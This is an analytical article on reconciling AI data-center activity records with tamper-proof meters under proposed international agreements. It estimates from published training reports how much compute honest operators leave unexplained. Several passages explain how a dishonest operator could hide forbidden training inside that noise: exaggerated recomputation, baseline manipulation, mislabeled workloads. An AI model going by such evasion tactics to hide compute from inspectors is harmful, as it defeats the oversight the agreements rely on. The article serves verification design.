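# How much compute honest AI data centers leave unexplained

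## Reconciling activity records with meters, and what counts as unexplained

An AI data center houses thousands of specialized chips, which companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have outside inspectors check what those chips do. The operator (the company or state that runs the data center) would declare its training runs and the work of its AI agents. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own by planning, writing code and calling other software. The inspector would hold readings from meters that the operator cannot alter. Reconciliation means comparing the declared total with the metered total over the same period.

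Activity records never match the meters exactly. Chips fail, jobs crash and restart, technicians test repaired machines, and researchers abandon experiments without recording what they were. An honest operator therefore ends every month with some compute use that it cannot document, and a dishonest one could pass off forbidden work as the same kind of use. The amount that honest operators leave unexplained limits how small a violation an inspector can hope to catch. No published study appears to measure that amount directly, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence: reports on training runs, job records from shared clusters, operators' accounts of their maintenance, and power measurements.

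A chip-hour is one AI chip powered and available for one hour, whatever it does in that hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Developers count training compute in FLOPs.

### Why the two totals have to agree

Many proposals set their limit on the compute used to make a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes this as a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so that inspectors have to verify everything beyond it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 FLOP per second. If a data center ran 100,000 of these chips for a year at 40 percent of peak, one percent of its chip-hours would come to about 1.3 ×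 10^25 FLOP. In theory, that unexplained one percent would be enough to train a model above the European threshold, though the operator would still have to combine the scattered hours into a usable training run.

Research by AI agents makes the problem harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that restricts research as well as training, and proposes that classifiers screen the prompts, tool use and outputs of all inference (the running of finished models) for signs of restricted work. But an operator with undeclared chip-hours could run the same agents unscreened on other machines in the same building. Research agents presumably also need less compute than a frontier training run, so less unexplained compute could be tolerated.

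The totals must agree, but their agreement does not show that the work is labeled truthfully. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to spend 80 percent of a facility on inference and 20 percent on training while the whole facility works on one large training run. That declaration accounts for every chip-hour but mislabels most of them. An inspector therefore has to confirm both that the declared work is what the operator says it is and that there is no other work. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers both in one article, under which parties accept continuous verification of total chip usage, declare their workloads, and let inspectors rerun some of them. Where these methods cannot give enough assurance, the same article requires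 the operator to switch the hardware off, so an honest operator with untidy records could be forced to shut down.

### Compute accounting and its three methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the search for undeclared work "compute accounting". The inspector verifies how much AI compute the operator used, then verifies that declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all. Earlier writers used the term more narrowly, for an estimate of what one customer consumed on one cluster. Work on export controls still uses the narrower sense. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) would have a cloud provider multiply peak speed, utilization, active seconds and number of chips for each job, add up the jobs, and check the sum against the accelerator-hours on the customer's bill. Both figures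 come from the provider's own records. Between rival states, the inspector needs a total from another source, and Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the unit that feeds each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras around them.

The operator then has to use that total to show that too few unverified chip-hours or operations remain for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this argument and notes that it is often not trivial to make. The main difficulty is that a powered chip may be doing almost any amount of arithmetic. Baker and colleagues cite utilization rates from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and they propose three partly compatible ways around this problem.

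One way is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator used them efficiently. It rests on model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that a model strictly requires, as a share of the chips' theoretical peak. The declared work then accounts for this much:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

Suppose the meters show 10,000 chips powered for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The operator declares a single training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector assumes an MFU of 50 percent. The run then accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours (10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5)), which leaves 1.6 million, or 23 percent of the total, apparently unexplained. But suppose the operator was honest and its real MFU was only 40 percent. The run then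 took 6.9 million chip-hours, so nearly 1.4 million of the 1.6 million went into the declared run.

The inspector could close this gap by assuming an MFU of 40 percent. But an operator that secretly reached 50 percent could then finish the declared run early and have 1.4 million chip-hours left over, enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its accounts would still balance. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to assume a high MFU. They recognize that an honest operator may then be unable to account for its own use, and suggest that inspectors aim for the best MFU achievable in practice and help the operator reach it, perhaps with compensation. That seems workable for one big run on a standard design, but less so for several hundred small experiments, each with its own code and efficiency.

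An inspector can instead try to count the operations that the chips carried out, by multiplying measured power by the chips' energy efficiency and adding up over the period. For the declared side of the ledger the formula becomes:

hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones, as a share of peak. The ratio of HFU to MFU is therefore the number of operations executed for each one the model needs. To be cautious, the inspector assumes a low ratio, and in the strictest case a ratio of 1. The energy efficiency estimate is a weak point, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly.

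Even a perfect count of operations would differ from the operator's declared figure, because engineers routinely have chips repeat some calculations. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them fills the chips' memory, so engineers often discard them and have the chips compute them again. Scher and Thiergart point out that this recomputation makes chips perform more operations than the workload requires, and that an operator could exploit the difference to hide illicit work. Suppose an operator declares 10^25 FLOP while the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who expected a ratio of 1 between executed and declared operations would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, even though the excess came entirely from recomputation.

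*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the operation counts needed to calculate how large the effect can get. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, the forward pass takes 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h operations, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, s is their length in tokens and h is the width of the model. The backward pass takes twice as many, so repeating the whole forward pass increases the total by one third. Engineers can instead repeat only the part of the attention calculation that uses the most memory relative to its arithmetic. This adds 4Bs²h operations per layer, or about 2.6 percent for a model of width 16,384 reading sequences of 8,192 tokens.

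One full repetition of the forward pass would therefore produce a ratio below the round figure of 1.5, but the point holds at lower values too. The same declared run can raise the hardware total by 3 percent or by 33 percent, depending on a memory setting. There is no gap if the operator records the setting and the inspector can confirm it. But if the inspector has to take the operator's word, the operator can claim full repetition, use the setting that adds only 3 percent, and keep about 30 percent of the declared compute for other purposes. Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement cap the ratio. They note that a cap of exactly 1 would make training substantially less efficient, while for inference the two measures are equal by default.

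Their remaining method gives up on counting arithmetic and checks whether each stretch of chip time looks, from outside, like the work the operator declared for it:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified workload

A signature may be a pattern of power draw over time or of data moving in and out of a server. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test using a coil that senses the current flowing to a GPU (the usual type of AI chip). A monitor built on 23.4 hours of recordings detected all 188 episodes of prohibited training that the experimenters inserted between periods of declared inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held for 10,000 chips with a coil each, the inspector would receive over a thousand false alarms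 an hour and would need some way of pooling them.

### What the gap is made of

Whichever method the inspector uses, the books have the same structure:

metered use = recorded productive use + recorded unproductive use + idle time + unrecorded use + measurement error

Recorded productive use is work that the operator can document and that ended up in a model or an answer. Recorded unproductive use covers documented crashed jobs, repeated steps, hardware tests and failed experiments. Idle time is when chips had power but no job. Unrecorded use is everything else the chips did, whether honest or not. Measurement error can be positive or negative.

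This identity yields two quantities that are easy to confuse. Gross loss is the number of chip-hours that add nothing to a finished product, whether or not a record covers them. The unexplained residual is metered compute minus the compute that acceptable records support. Most published evidence concerns gross loss because it costs operators money, but an inspector cares about the residual.

Compute can be wasted and still be explained. Suppose a training job holds 1,000 chips and needs 20 hours of computation. Every three hours it saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. After 11 hours a chip fails and the job crashes. The last checkpoint was at hour 9, so two hours of work are lost, and engineers need another hour to replace the machine and restart. The job then repeats the lost work and finishes 23 hours after it began. The gross loss is three hours on 1,000 chips,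 or 3,000 chip-hours out of 23,000. If the operator can produce the scheduler's start and stop times, the error message, the step numbers on both sides of the crash and the repair ticket, all 3,000 wasted chip-hours are explained and the job adds nothing to the residual. If the crash also destroyed the log, the residual rises by up to 3,000 chip-hours, although the waste is the same.

The opposite also happens. A researcher runs a group of agents over a weekend, and they use 5,000 chip-hours and find something useful, but nobody keeps the transcripts. Gross loss is zero, but all 5,000 chip-hours are unexplained.

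An operator's own log is worth little on its own, because the operator could use a false crash report to hide work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of proposals by Scher and Thiergart, who both work there, describes the usual remedy, in which the data center logs its chip activity and inspectors rerun a fraction of it on hardware that both sides trust. For training, inspectors take two neighboring checkpoints and test whether the declared code and data lead from one to the other. The operator therefore has to keep the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds.

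A large successful run leaves that kind of trail almost automatically. Short tests, crashed jobs and abandoned experiments often don't, because a job that crashes before its second checkpoint leaves no pair of checkpoints to test. The best evidence is therefore scarcest where honest operators waste the most compute. Baker and colleagues worry that operators will claim to have run the same workload more often than they did, and propose that inspectors look for near-duplicate submissions and insist that they be rare. But an honest run that crashes often also produces near-duplicates through rollbacks, in which a job returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the steps after it.

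To check inference, including inference for agents, inspectors would rerun a random sample of prompts, which the operator would need to have stored. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing the data, so privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost. Some AI companies let customers opt out of data retention, and the meter would still count the chip-hours used for those customers, but inspectors would have no prompts to rerun.

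*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes evidence that does not depend on how well the operator keeps records. The inspector captures all traffic in and out of the cluster and stores a timestamped hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator later shows that its declared workloads correspond to the hashed traffic. This creates a tamper-evident record of what passed through and when, even for a job that crashed. But the operator still has to match the traffic to a workload, so an experiment whose code nobody kept would remain unexplained.

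Idle time also needs evidence. An idle chip draws less power than a busy one, and an inspector may accept low power draw as proof of idleness if someone has already recorded what idling looks like on that hardware. In the supply-current experiment, a monitor with no idle time in its reference recordings was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time. If the operator can show neither an idle signature nor a scheduler entry, the idle hours belong in the residual, along with unrecorded use.

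Activity records can be wrong, just as meters can. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compares the MFU that training jobs reported with a separate hardware measure. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54.27 percent, while the hardware measure was 25.58 percent. The training software had used the wrong width for part of the model and so counted operations that never took place. An operator relying on that log would, in good faith, have declared about twice the compute the chips performed. Such an error makes the residual too small or even negative, which could hide real undeclared work. The study traced two such miscounts to the same software. Even with the 82 affected jobs excluded, 16.7 percent of the rest differed from the hardware measure by more than ten percentage points.

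Figures that operators compile for regulators will not fill the gap either. Erben and colleagues advise that a model's training compute under the EU AI Act should include only the final training run, not discarded experimental branches. That is sensible for judging how capable a model is, but an inspector reconciling records with meters needs to see the discarded work too. Their tolerances are also too loose for reconciliation. They report that estimates from hardware use and from model size can differ by up to a factor of two, and treat only a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, whereas in the 100,000-chip example one percent was already too much.

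### Goodput, ETTR, MFU and HFU

Most of the available numbers are engineers' measures of how well a cluster performs. None of these measures was designed for inspections, and each leaves out something different.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput | time on steps kept in the final result ÷ wall-clock time of the run | slow steps, chips outside the run, all other jobs |
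| Effective training time ratio (ETTR) | productive running time ÷ wall-clock time available to the job | slow steps, chips that no job holds |
| MFU | model FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP per second | later discarding of steps; downtime, if the average covers only running time |
| HFU | hardware FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP per second | the same as MFU, and also recomputation, which counts as use |

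The crashed job spent 20 of its 23 hours on steps that survived, so its goodput is 87 percent. Its ETTR is also 87 percent if the clock starts when the job does. Some studies also count time spent queueing, and if the job waited two hours for its chips, its ETTR falls to 80 percent. That drop doesn't measure lost chip-hours, because other jobs may have been using the chips in the meantime. Treating one minus ETTR as wasted compute therefore overstates the waste in studies that count queueing.

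Suppose the job ran at an MFU of 40 percent whenever it was computing. Engineers who average over running time will report 40 percent despite the crash, because the two hours of lost work ran at the same MFU as the rest. If they average over all 23 hours and count only the steps that survived, they will report 35 percent. If the job also repeated every forward pass to save memory, its HFU while running was about 53 percent. The higher HFU in this case reflects repeated arithmetic, which doesn't make the job progress any faster.

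A low MFU does not by itself mean that hours are missing, because a chip working on a declared job at 40 percent of peak is still occupied for the full hour. That hour is accounted for once the inspector accepts the MFU. The question for the inspector is whether the operator could have done the same job in less time and used the remaining time for other work. None of the four measures shows whether the operator kept a record. Their values for the crashed job are the same with or without the log, but the residual is zero with it and 3,000 chip-hours without it. Goodput and ETTR can put a ceiling on how much a run's failures might add to the residual, but the logs determine how much of it is unexplained.

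### Why the spread matters more than the average

A large overhead need not trouble an inspector if it is steady and known. Consider two data centers, each with 7.2 million metered chip-hours a month. At one, the honest residual is 10 percent every month, give or take half a percentage point. At the other it averages only 3 percent but swings by three points either way. Each operator now hides work worth 3 percent of the total, or 216,000 chip-hours. At the first data center the residual climbs to about 13 percent, well outside anything the inspector has seen there. At the second it climbs to around 6 percent, which the same operator has reached before without hiding anything. The data center with the smaller average gap is the easier one to cheat in. What limits detection is the noise floor, the range of residuals that an honest operator would produce, and within it the spread does more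 harm than the average. (How to set an alarm threshold from that range is a statistical matter with its own complications.)

Subtracting the average requires knowing it, and the operator has an incentive to influence the estimate. If an operator hides 3 percent from the first month onward, the baseline will include that 3 percent. The supply-current study had a similar problem. If the operator trains a model while the inspector records the reference signals, the monitor can later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work. Baselines from a period of closer supervision would help, as would baselines from other sites, to the extent that those sites are comparable.

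Honest overhead also changes over time. New chips fail at different rates from old ones, and a cluster behaves differently in its first months than it does a year later. Missing logs from thousands of small, unrelated jobs are less harmful than their share of the residual suggests, because they tend to average out from month to month, but a fault common to all jobs does not. When engineers correct a faulty counting formula in the training software, every affected declaration can change on the same day, and the residual jumps even though the chips are doing the same work as before.

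An inspector who finds such a jump has milder options than declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, and in extreme cases a demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Each step burdens the operator more than the last, and an honest operator with erratic records would face them repeatedly.

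## What reports on single training runs show

Developers sometimes publish the goodput or effective training time of their own runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that releases the weights of its models, gives one of the fuller accounts. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters (about 23 billion of 501 billion) for any one token. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Goodput for the whole period was 77.0 percent.

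### Where Beam's chip-hours went

Running 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days takes about 3.23 million chip-hours. Goodput was 77.0 percent, so about 743,000 of those chip-hours added nothing to the finished model. About 251,000 of the 743,000 came from 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other purposes. The training job also recovered 103 times. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, tearing down the job and rescheduling it, and 4.2 minutes restarting the trainer.

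| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept in the final model | 2,487,000 | 77.0% |
| Other purposes | 251,000 | 7.8% |
| 103 recoveries, if each took 9.7 minutes | 102,000 | 3.2% |
| Remainder | 390,000 | 12.1% |

So 103 median recoveries account for only about 3 of the 23 missing percentage points, and more than half of the loss is in a row that lists the remainder after subtraction.

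Multiplying the median restart time by the number of restarts can underestimate total downtime, because the median doesn't reflect how long the longest restarts last. If five restarts take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 360 minutes, five times the median is 50 minutes, but the cluster is down for 398. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes similarly long delays in the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 GPUs. The median interval between automatic retries was 11 minutes, close to Beam's restart time. But the 73 retries formed 12 chains, and only a third of the chains ended in a working job. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours when engineers restored the job by hand. At one point, contention for storage made initialization alone take over eight hours.

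Reflection also had long interruptions, including several power events that took down its entire fleet and a software bug that left jobs hanging after a network card failed, until a watchdog timer killed them. The 9.7 minutes also count only the time until the first resumed step, so they leave out the work that the job then had to repeat. Reflection saved a full pretraining checkpoint every 250 steps. If the 103 interruptions caused the whole remainder of 390,000 chip-hours, each accounted for another 37 minutes on average, partly in long outages and partly in repeated steps.

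All of this is gross loss, and the operator could probably explain much of it. Reflection's on-call engineers recorded each failure and restart in a shared logbook, with times and remedies. The training software kept a timeline of named phases, tagged with the machine and training step, which the company used to automate its goodput accounting. An operator could use those records to document most of the 492,000 chip-hours lost to interruptions, though an inspector would still want checkpoints to test the repeated steps.

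Records of the Beam run can't explain the 251,000 chip-hours of other use, because the run wasn't using the chips during those hours. The operator would need good records of whatever else ran on those days. At the Beam run's average speed, those chip-hours would have supplied about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of Beam's pretraining compute.

### A baseline that moved within three weeks

For the last 20 percent of the steps, the company relaunched the job with the fixes it had collected, including new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2 percent to 92.3 percent over the final 3.4 days.

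The fixes may have raised goodput by less than 19 points. If the 1.7 days of other use all fell before the relaunch, and the 73.2 percent figure counts them as lost time, then goodput without them would have been about 81 percent, and the fixes would have added 11 points.

Either way, the change would be a problem for an inspector who had based the allowance for losses on the first 18 days. If the inspector had kept using the earlier loss rate, the operator could have diverted 96,000 of the roughly 501,000 chip-hours supplied in the last 3.4 days, or 19 percent, without exceeding the allowance.

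The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The time-weighted average of 73.2 percent over 18.5 days and 92.3 percent over 3.4 days is 76.2 percent, not the published 77.0. The difference is about 27,000 chip-hours, which is too large to come from rounding. The figures may cover slightly different windows or treat the other uses of the cluster differently. The discrepancy is harmless in a technical report, but an inspector looking for one percent of the compute would have to ask about it.

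### The slow return to full speed

Beam's MFU recovered only gradually after each restart, so it had many slow steps, which don't lower goodput. MFU took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its plateau and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. In 19 attempts, the job crashed again before MFU had fully recovered. Reflection estimates that a typical restart took roughly an hour from end to end, and it counts the slow recovery as lower average MFU instead of lower goodput.

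The run's MFU was 21 percent in steady operation but averaged 18 percent over all executed steps, including the warm-up after restarts. If every retained step had run at the steady speed, the same work would have taken a seventh less time, or about 355,000 fewer chip-hours. Both percentages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 240,000 to 460,000. Even the low end is about as many chip-hours as the cluster used for other purposes.

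This matters a great deal if the inspector counts chip-hours and assumes an efficiency. Reflection approximates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, and Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company puts each chip's peak at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At an MFU of 21 percent, the declared run accounts for 1.96 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed this MFU and accepted no records of downtime would find 1.27 million chip-hours unexplained, or 39 percent of the total, even though the company hid nothing.

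With the average of 18 percent, the declared run accounts for 2.29 million chip-hours, still about 195,000 fewer than the retained steps took. Rounding explains perhaps a third of that shortfall. Reflection warns that its MFU measurements use different averaging windows, which may explain more of it.

A log of step times would show the climb after each restart, but it would not establish the cause, because a job also slows down if the operator diverts some of its capacity. The inspector would want to see the same curve after every restart, and preferably in a supervised test run.

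### Reinforcement learning can lose its output

Reflection later trained Beam with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how those attempts are graded. This stage used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or some 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the pretraining run. It produced more than 100 million rollouts, each of which is one attempt at a task, including any tool calls. Around 80 percent of the job's resources were inference machines, which generated the rollouts, while the trainer used the results to update the model.

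The company recorded 99 failures in this deployment, and automatic recovery resolved 89 of them. In two cases it failed and engineers restored service by hand, and in seven more something interrupted the automatic attempt. In the remaining case service came back, but the record doesn't show whether software or an engineer restored it. Reflection cautions that these figures describe recovery outcomes, not availability or how often failures occur. They also can't be converted into chip-hours, because a recovery may take a minute or a day.

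Trainer failures, about 16 percent of the total, forced the whole job to restart, but the company saved a checkpoint every two steps, so the trainer never had to repeat more than two. When an inference machine failed, the trainer could usually continue, but the unfinished rollouts on that machine were lost and the software restarted them from the original prompt. Finished rollouts could also be lost if the trainer had not yet copied them. One batch lost about 7 percent of its rollout groups when a fault took down several racks.

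These losses are harder to document than a pretraining crash. The meter counted the chips' work, but the text they generated may no longer exist, so an inspector who reruns a sample would have nothing to compare it with. The operator may still have the prompt, the time the software assigned it to a machine, and network logs from the isolated environment where the model used its tools. These records would make it plausible that a rollout was under way, but they would not prove what the chips generated. The retry also leaves a near-duplicate of the lost attempt, which inspectors would have reason to distrust.

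The number of chip-hours lost this way depends on how far each rollout had progressed. For scale, one percent of the inference machines' time over the four weeks would be about 56,000 chip-hours.

### Llama 3 and Meta's later runs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is older than Beam's figures, and later papers often cite it. It covers 54 days of pretraining for a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or data, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times. Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90 percent.

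"Higher than 90 percent" is too vague for reconciliation. If the run used all 16,384 chips throughout, the 54 days came to 21.2 million chip-hours, of which up to 2.1 million could have been lost. At the speed Meta reports for these chips in its main configuration, that many chip-hours would supply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine-tenths of Beam's pretraining compute. Throughput also varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because midday heat slowed the chips. This variation should average out over a month, unless the month is hotter or cooler than the one in which the inspector set the baseline.

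Meta's table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1 percent, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 percent. The counts add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only about 95, so the percentage is more likely to be wrong than the count. Because of this error, the text attributes 58.7 percent of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, but the counts give 64.0 percent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats the 30.1 percent figure years later. The error does not change the number of chip-hours lost.

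Meta's later runs seem to have gone better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 95 to 97 percent effective training time. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, counting eight GPUs to a server. Only 7 of the 678 interruptions in the paper's table have the cause "unknown", but another 61 are listed as watchdog timeouts, which are more a symptom than a cause.

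An operator can apparently label nearly every interruption. The labels alone are of limited help to an inspector, because the amount of compute left unexplained depends on how long each interruption lasted and whether anything corroborates it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption (wrong results without an error message) to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days.

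The same paper gives a calculated, rather than recorded, effective training time of 44 percent for 100,000 GPUs. The researchers estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and stall training for 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in 18 for training.

### Google and ByteDance

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows how much depends on the definition. Google trained the models on several pods, each with 8,960 of its own TPU v5p AI chips, in more than one data center. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each interruption lasted only tens of seconds because the software continued training on the remaining chips. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time. Roughly half of the remaining time went to reconfiguring the system after failures, and the other half to rare cases where reconfiguring failed.

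But around 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks that engineers made while debugging the model. Without those, about 89 percent of the time went to steps that moved the model forward, which is the closer equivalent of Beam's goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) defines goodput as the rate of effective training progress but gives 93 percent for the run. With only two pods, the 4-point difference would be about 18,000 chip-hours a day.

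Repeated steps can be easy to explain. When a training metric looked suspicious, Google's software immediately repeated the step with identical inputs and compared checksums from each chip. It did this for about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of the repeats revealed hardware corruption. An inspector could also rerun such a step if the operator kept its inputs. Explaining a rollback for debugging depends more on whether an engineer wrote down why the job was rolled back and what changed.

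The highest figure comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects faults and restarts jobs, and reports on two pretraining jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One trained a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month. The abstract gives an ETTR of 97 percent for the dense job, but the results section reports that the cumulative ratio levelled off at up to 97 percent and later fell slightly, when engineers introduced training on long texts and the machines began to fail more often. The mixture-of-experts job had a lower ratio.

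ByteDance's engineers dealt with 175 incidents in the three-month job, about two a day, and 125 in the one-month job, about four a day, on the same kind of cluster. Wan and colleagues suggest that custom optimizations made rollbacks and manual restarts more likely in the mixture-of-experts job. An inspector's baseline from one model could therefore be wrong for the next, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

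Some of these restarts had nothing to do with failures. In a separate job on 1,000 GPUs, the team launched 28 runs within 10 days, partly because of infrastructure problems and partly to change the training method. After a manual restart, engineers sometimes deliberately went back several steps to check that the new code reproduced the old results exactly. The repeated steps add nothing to the model, but they produce two sets of outputs that should match, which is better evidence than most crashes leave.

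Both production jobs also became more efficient as engineers improved the code. By the end, MFU had risen to 1.25 times its initial level in the dense job and 1.58 times in the mixture-of-experts job. If an inspector used the mixture-of-experts job's final MFU as the standard, more than a third of the chip-hours from its first days would look unexplained.

### The runs side by side

| Run | Chips and period | Reported figure | Definition |
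|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144; 21.9 days | 77.0% | Time on retained steps ÷ total duration, including 1.7 days of other use |
| Beam, end of pretraining | 6,144; 3.4 days | 92.3% | Time on retained steps ÷ duration of the final stretch |
| Beam, midtraining on 32K-token texts | 69.0 hours | 81.3% | Goodput of two job segments, weighted by duration |
| Beam, midtraining on 512K-token texts | 24.8 hours | 86.1% | Goodput of the run |
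| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384; 54 days | Over 90% | Useful training time ÷ elapsed time |
| Recurring job at Meta | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Effective training time, after losses to failures |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 | 93.4% | Time spent computing, including repeated steps |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600; three months | Up to 97% | Productive training time ÷ wall-clock time, cumulative |
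| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600; one month | Lower than the dense job | Productive training time ÷ wall-clock time, cumulative |
| Solar Open | 504; 73 days of logs | 1.9 and 3.3 hours | Median downtime with automatic and manual recovery |

(Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining, which in Beam's case extended the length of text the model could handle.)

As reported, the percentages imply gross losses of 3 to 23 percent, partly because the definitions differ. Beam's overall goodput would be about 83 percent if the days of other use were excluded, and excluding the repeated steps lowers Gemini's figure to 89 percent. A real difference remains after these corrections.

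The frequency of interruptions varies even more. Beam had about 35 recoveries per million chip-hours, the Llama 3 run about 20 unexpected interruptions, and ByteDance's dense job about 8 incidents of all kinds. The comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly and Beam ran on a newer generation of chips. Still, an inspector who expected ByteDance's rate on Reflection's cluster would have been suspicious from the first week.

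### Which runs developers choose to describe

Nearly every row in the table belongs to a model that its developer finished and was willing to discuss. A company that abandons a run after two weeks of crashes has little reason to publish its goodput. The reports also tend to promote something. Wan and colleagues were presenting a system for keeping jobs running, and they put its best ETTR in the abstract. Salpekar and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because a low figure for ordinary training at 100,000 GPUs strengthens the case for their new method, for which they report 80 percent.

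The reported figure also depends on the period it covers. Reflection published figures of 77.0 percent for its whole pretraining run and 92.3 percent for the last stretch. If it had published only the second, readers would have thought its losses were a third of their actual level. Figures in the middle or high nineties are therefore better evidence of what a well-run flagship job can achieve than of what an inspector should expect from an ordinary one.

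Whether the unexplained residual is larger than these reports suggest depends on the records. Large runs probably have unusually good records, because an hour of downtime on thousands of chips is expensive enough to justify having two engineers on call around the clock, as Reflection did.

Goodput also excludes work done before the run starts. Before launching on the full cluster, Reflection ran the final configuration at reduced scale. It also trained a series of smaller models whenever it changed a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chip) or moved to another cluster. The 3.23 million chip-hours include none of this work. ByteDance's platform recorded incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, but the ETTR figures come from two jobs.

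## What failure models predict about repeated and waiting time

An inspector who doubts an operator's published figures can calculate how much time a run of a given size should lose to failures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the standard calculation in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*.

### The loss formula

Let c be the time a job stops to save a checkpoint, t the time between saves, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. The share of time lost is then

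L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

The first term is the time spent saving. A job that stops for 5 seconds every 10 minutes to save loses 0.8 percent of its time. The second term is repeated work. The cluster fails gλ times an hour, and each failure destroys t/2 of progress on average, because it is equally likely to happen at any moment between two saves.

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. To find the best interval, set the derivative to zero:

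dL/dt = −c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(gλ))

Putting this t back into the formula gives the smallest possible loss:

L = √(2cgλ)

At this interval, the job spends as much time saving as repeating lost work. Epoch AI notes that Young published an equivalent result in 1974.

The formula omits the wait between a crash and the first new training step. If that wait is R, it adds gλR to the loss. R doesn't depend on t, so the best interval stays the same. Doubling the number of chips doubles this added loss but raises the loss from saving and repeating by only 41 percent.

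### From 16,384 chips to 100,000

Suppose chips fail once per 50,000 chip-hours, a save stops the job for 10 seconds, and a restart takes 9.7 minutes, the median for Beam.

| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 7.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Lost to saving and repeating | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Lost to restarting | 5.3% | 32.3% |
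| Sum | 9.6% | 42.9% |

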